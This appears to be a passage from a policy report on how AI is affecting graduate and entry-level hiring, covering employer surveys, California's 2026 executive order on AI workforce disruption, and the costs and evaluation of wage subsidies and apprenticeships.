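Other surveys report a worse outlook. Drexel University's *College Hiring Outlook* (2026) found employers less optimistic than at any time in more than a decade. Employers with fewer than 500 staff were about 30% more likely than those with at least 4,000 to say they had no plans to hire recent graduates. The payroll study covers mainly larger firms, but if small employers are also cutting back, they can't be absorbing the graduates that large ones turn away.

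*Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) reports a survey of recruiters in which one in three employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. This is compatible with Strada's results, since a firm can replace some junior roles and create others, as IBM says it is doing.

Strada's findings about the work people do in their first jobs may matter more than its hiring figures. More than 40% of employers said AI had given entry-level staff more analytical work, and nearly as many said it had reduced routine administrative tasks. But about a third said it had reduced foundational or skill-building tasks. If those employers are right, more first jobs would not necessarily mean more skilled workers later. Their answers also cast doubt on the cohort example's assumption that everyone who stays for ten years learns as much as their predecessors did.

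### Public help for beginners

Governments can try to preserve routes into employment while employers work out how many people they need. Most of the new American rules on AI and jobs instead require employers to report layoffs, which does not directly help people who have never had a job.

On 21 May 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to prepare workers, small businesses and communities for disruption from AI. The order took effect immediately (DLA Piper, *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI workforce disruption*, 2026). It sets up reviews of state policy but does not regulate AI directly (Akin Gump, *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts*, 2026).

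Under the order, the state will use California Volunteers, its volunteering and service agency, to help the long-term unemployed and to provide essential training for entry-level workers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). The order also calls for a single website where Californians can find government services, and for recommendations on changing incentives so that companies develop AI in ways that benefit the public. Those incentives could eventually include some that affect hiring.

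In June, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) said the state had invested nearly $750,000 in a statewide AI workforce strategy, which the California Workforce Association will develop to help local workforce boards prepare people for new jobs. The money pays for a plan, and any training places would need a separate budget. After six months, an order that consists largely of reviews and recommendations can't have had much effect on hiring. A fair test would be whether the reviews lead to programmes, and whether more Californians then start a first job than would have otherwise.

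Wage subsidies and apprenticeships affect hiring more directly. A wage subsidy covers part of an employer's cost of hiring someone. An apprenticeship scheme usually also requires the employer to provide training, and often to let an outside body check what the apprentice has learned. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme combines the two. A subsidy without a training requirement could end up funding junior jobs that teach very little.

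Any subsidy also pays for hires that employers would have made anyway. In the cohort example, employers have cut their intake from 1,000 beginners a year to 800. Suppose the government offers $10,000 for each beginner hired and the intake rises to 900. The government pays $9 million for 100 extra first jobs, or $90,000 each. Since 60% of beginners stay for ten years, each additional experienced worker costs $150,000.

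If the government paid only for hires above 800, the same 100 jobs would cost $1 million. But it would have to know that employers would hire 800 without the subsidy, and set a threshold for each firm. A shrinking firm might get nothing for keeping its trainees, while one that was expanding anyway would collect the money. If the scheme had an age limit, firms could also replace older beginners with subsidised younger ones, which would leave a 35-year-old changing careers worse off.

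A government could test whether a scheme works by choosing some regions by lottery to start it a year before the others. It should count additional first jobs rather than subsidies paid, and check some years later how many of the recruits are still in the occupation and what they can do. Without the later check, a scheme that fills places for 12 months and leaves people unemployed in the 13th would look like a success.
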